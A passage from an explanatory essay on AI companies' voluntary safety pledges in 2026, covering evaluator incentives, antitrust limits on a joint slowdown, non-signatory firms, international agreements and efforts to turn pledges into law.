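Finding a fault is also of little use if no one acts on it. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, including standards to measure against, ways to report failures to outsiders and a duty to fix them. Otherwise, she warns, evaluation may become a "checkbox exercise".

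An evaluator who depends on the company for future work may also be lenient, like New York's emissions inspectors. Musk proposed that rivals test each other's models, including those of several Chinese companies, before release. A competitor has a strong incentive to look for faults, but it also has reasons to exaggerate them and to learn about the other firm's technology. A small group of firms that meets repeatedly might also agree to pass each other's models.

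Government reviewers have no such stake, but outsiders also need a way to check their work. A separate federal process, also voluntary, reviews new frontier models under a framework that the government had kept confidential. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, the advocacy group ARI and its allies asked him to publish the framework. Without the text, customers and rivals could not tell what a company had agreed to, let alone whether it had complied.

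### When an agreement looks like a cartel

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among the leading AI companies to release better models more slowly would resemble a cartel's decision to produce less, and it might serve the same purpose. In Gan's model, a shared slowdown more than triples each lab's expected value, but the calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting.

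Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court held that antitrust law does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful.

Informal government approval doesn't protect companies from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials who knew about a price-fixing scheme and went along with it could not make it legal. Companies that want to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI would be much safer legally with an exemption from Congress, or with a law that sets the limit directly.

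AI companies can do a good deal about safety without legislation or an antitrust exemption. Each company can decide by itself to admit evaluators or delay a model, even if it hopes that others will follow. Competitors in many industries also develop common test methods, which carries less legal risk than agreeing on prices, output or release dates. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. This is plainly true of OpenAI's own conduct, but less clearly so of a joint slowdown.

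### Firms outside the agreement

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord's signatories are all American. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. A firm that stays out of a pledge keeps whatever advantage it gets from less safe practices. It may even gain customers from the signatories if they become slower or more restrictive.

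Amodei accepts that this limits what democracies can do alone. He wrote that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over companies in authoritarian countries, chiefly China, allowed, because beyond that point unrestrained projects would pull ahead. Anthropic's revised policy applies the same reasoning to rival companies rather than countries.

That lead may be short. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by six or seven months. A similar lead would be far shorter than the 51 months that separate racing from a common rule in Gan's model. Half a year could still be enough to finish a particular safeguard, as OpenAI did in a matter of weeks, but it would not be enough to wait for a new science of alignment.

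In his essay, Amodei ranks possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder. A speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still, but Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side with a deterrent. The comparison makes the speed limit look a little more workable than it is, because satellites could count missile silos but can't detect improvements to an algorithm.

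### From pledge to law

A pledge that does little to restrain rivals can still help legislators write a rule that does. Companies that try a safeguard learn what resources it takes and where it fails, and legislators can then require a safeguard they know is possible. OpenAI's estimate of 20 per cent for monitoring is useful to a regulator whatever happens to OpenAI's own policy. The accord raises the possibility of turning its measures into laws or regulations.

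Several companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and California's 2025 law now requires large developers to publish one and follow it. But the companies still write the frameworks themselves, and a developer may weaken its framework after a rival's release if it publishes the new version with a justification. The law thus makes it harder to break a promise quietly, but a company can still fairly easily lower its standards to match a rival if it does so openly. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, since they can now face penalties for falling short.

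Hassabis has suggested a stronger arrangement, an American standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is private, but stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and it can fine them or bar them from the business. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an AI version in September. It would work much like a common rule if companies had to join in order to sell frontier models, but would be another joint pledge if membership were voluntary.

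A pledge can also take the place of a law. Legislators under pressure to act in September could point to the accord and say the companies had dealt with the problem. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it did not choose.

Companies' responses to proposed legislation are a better guide to their intentions. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill to require outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies, within days of promising to admit them itself. A company that has already committed to outside evaluation loses nothing when its rivals have to accept it too. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and the revised version set no binding federal safety standards, according to the news outlet Transformer.
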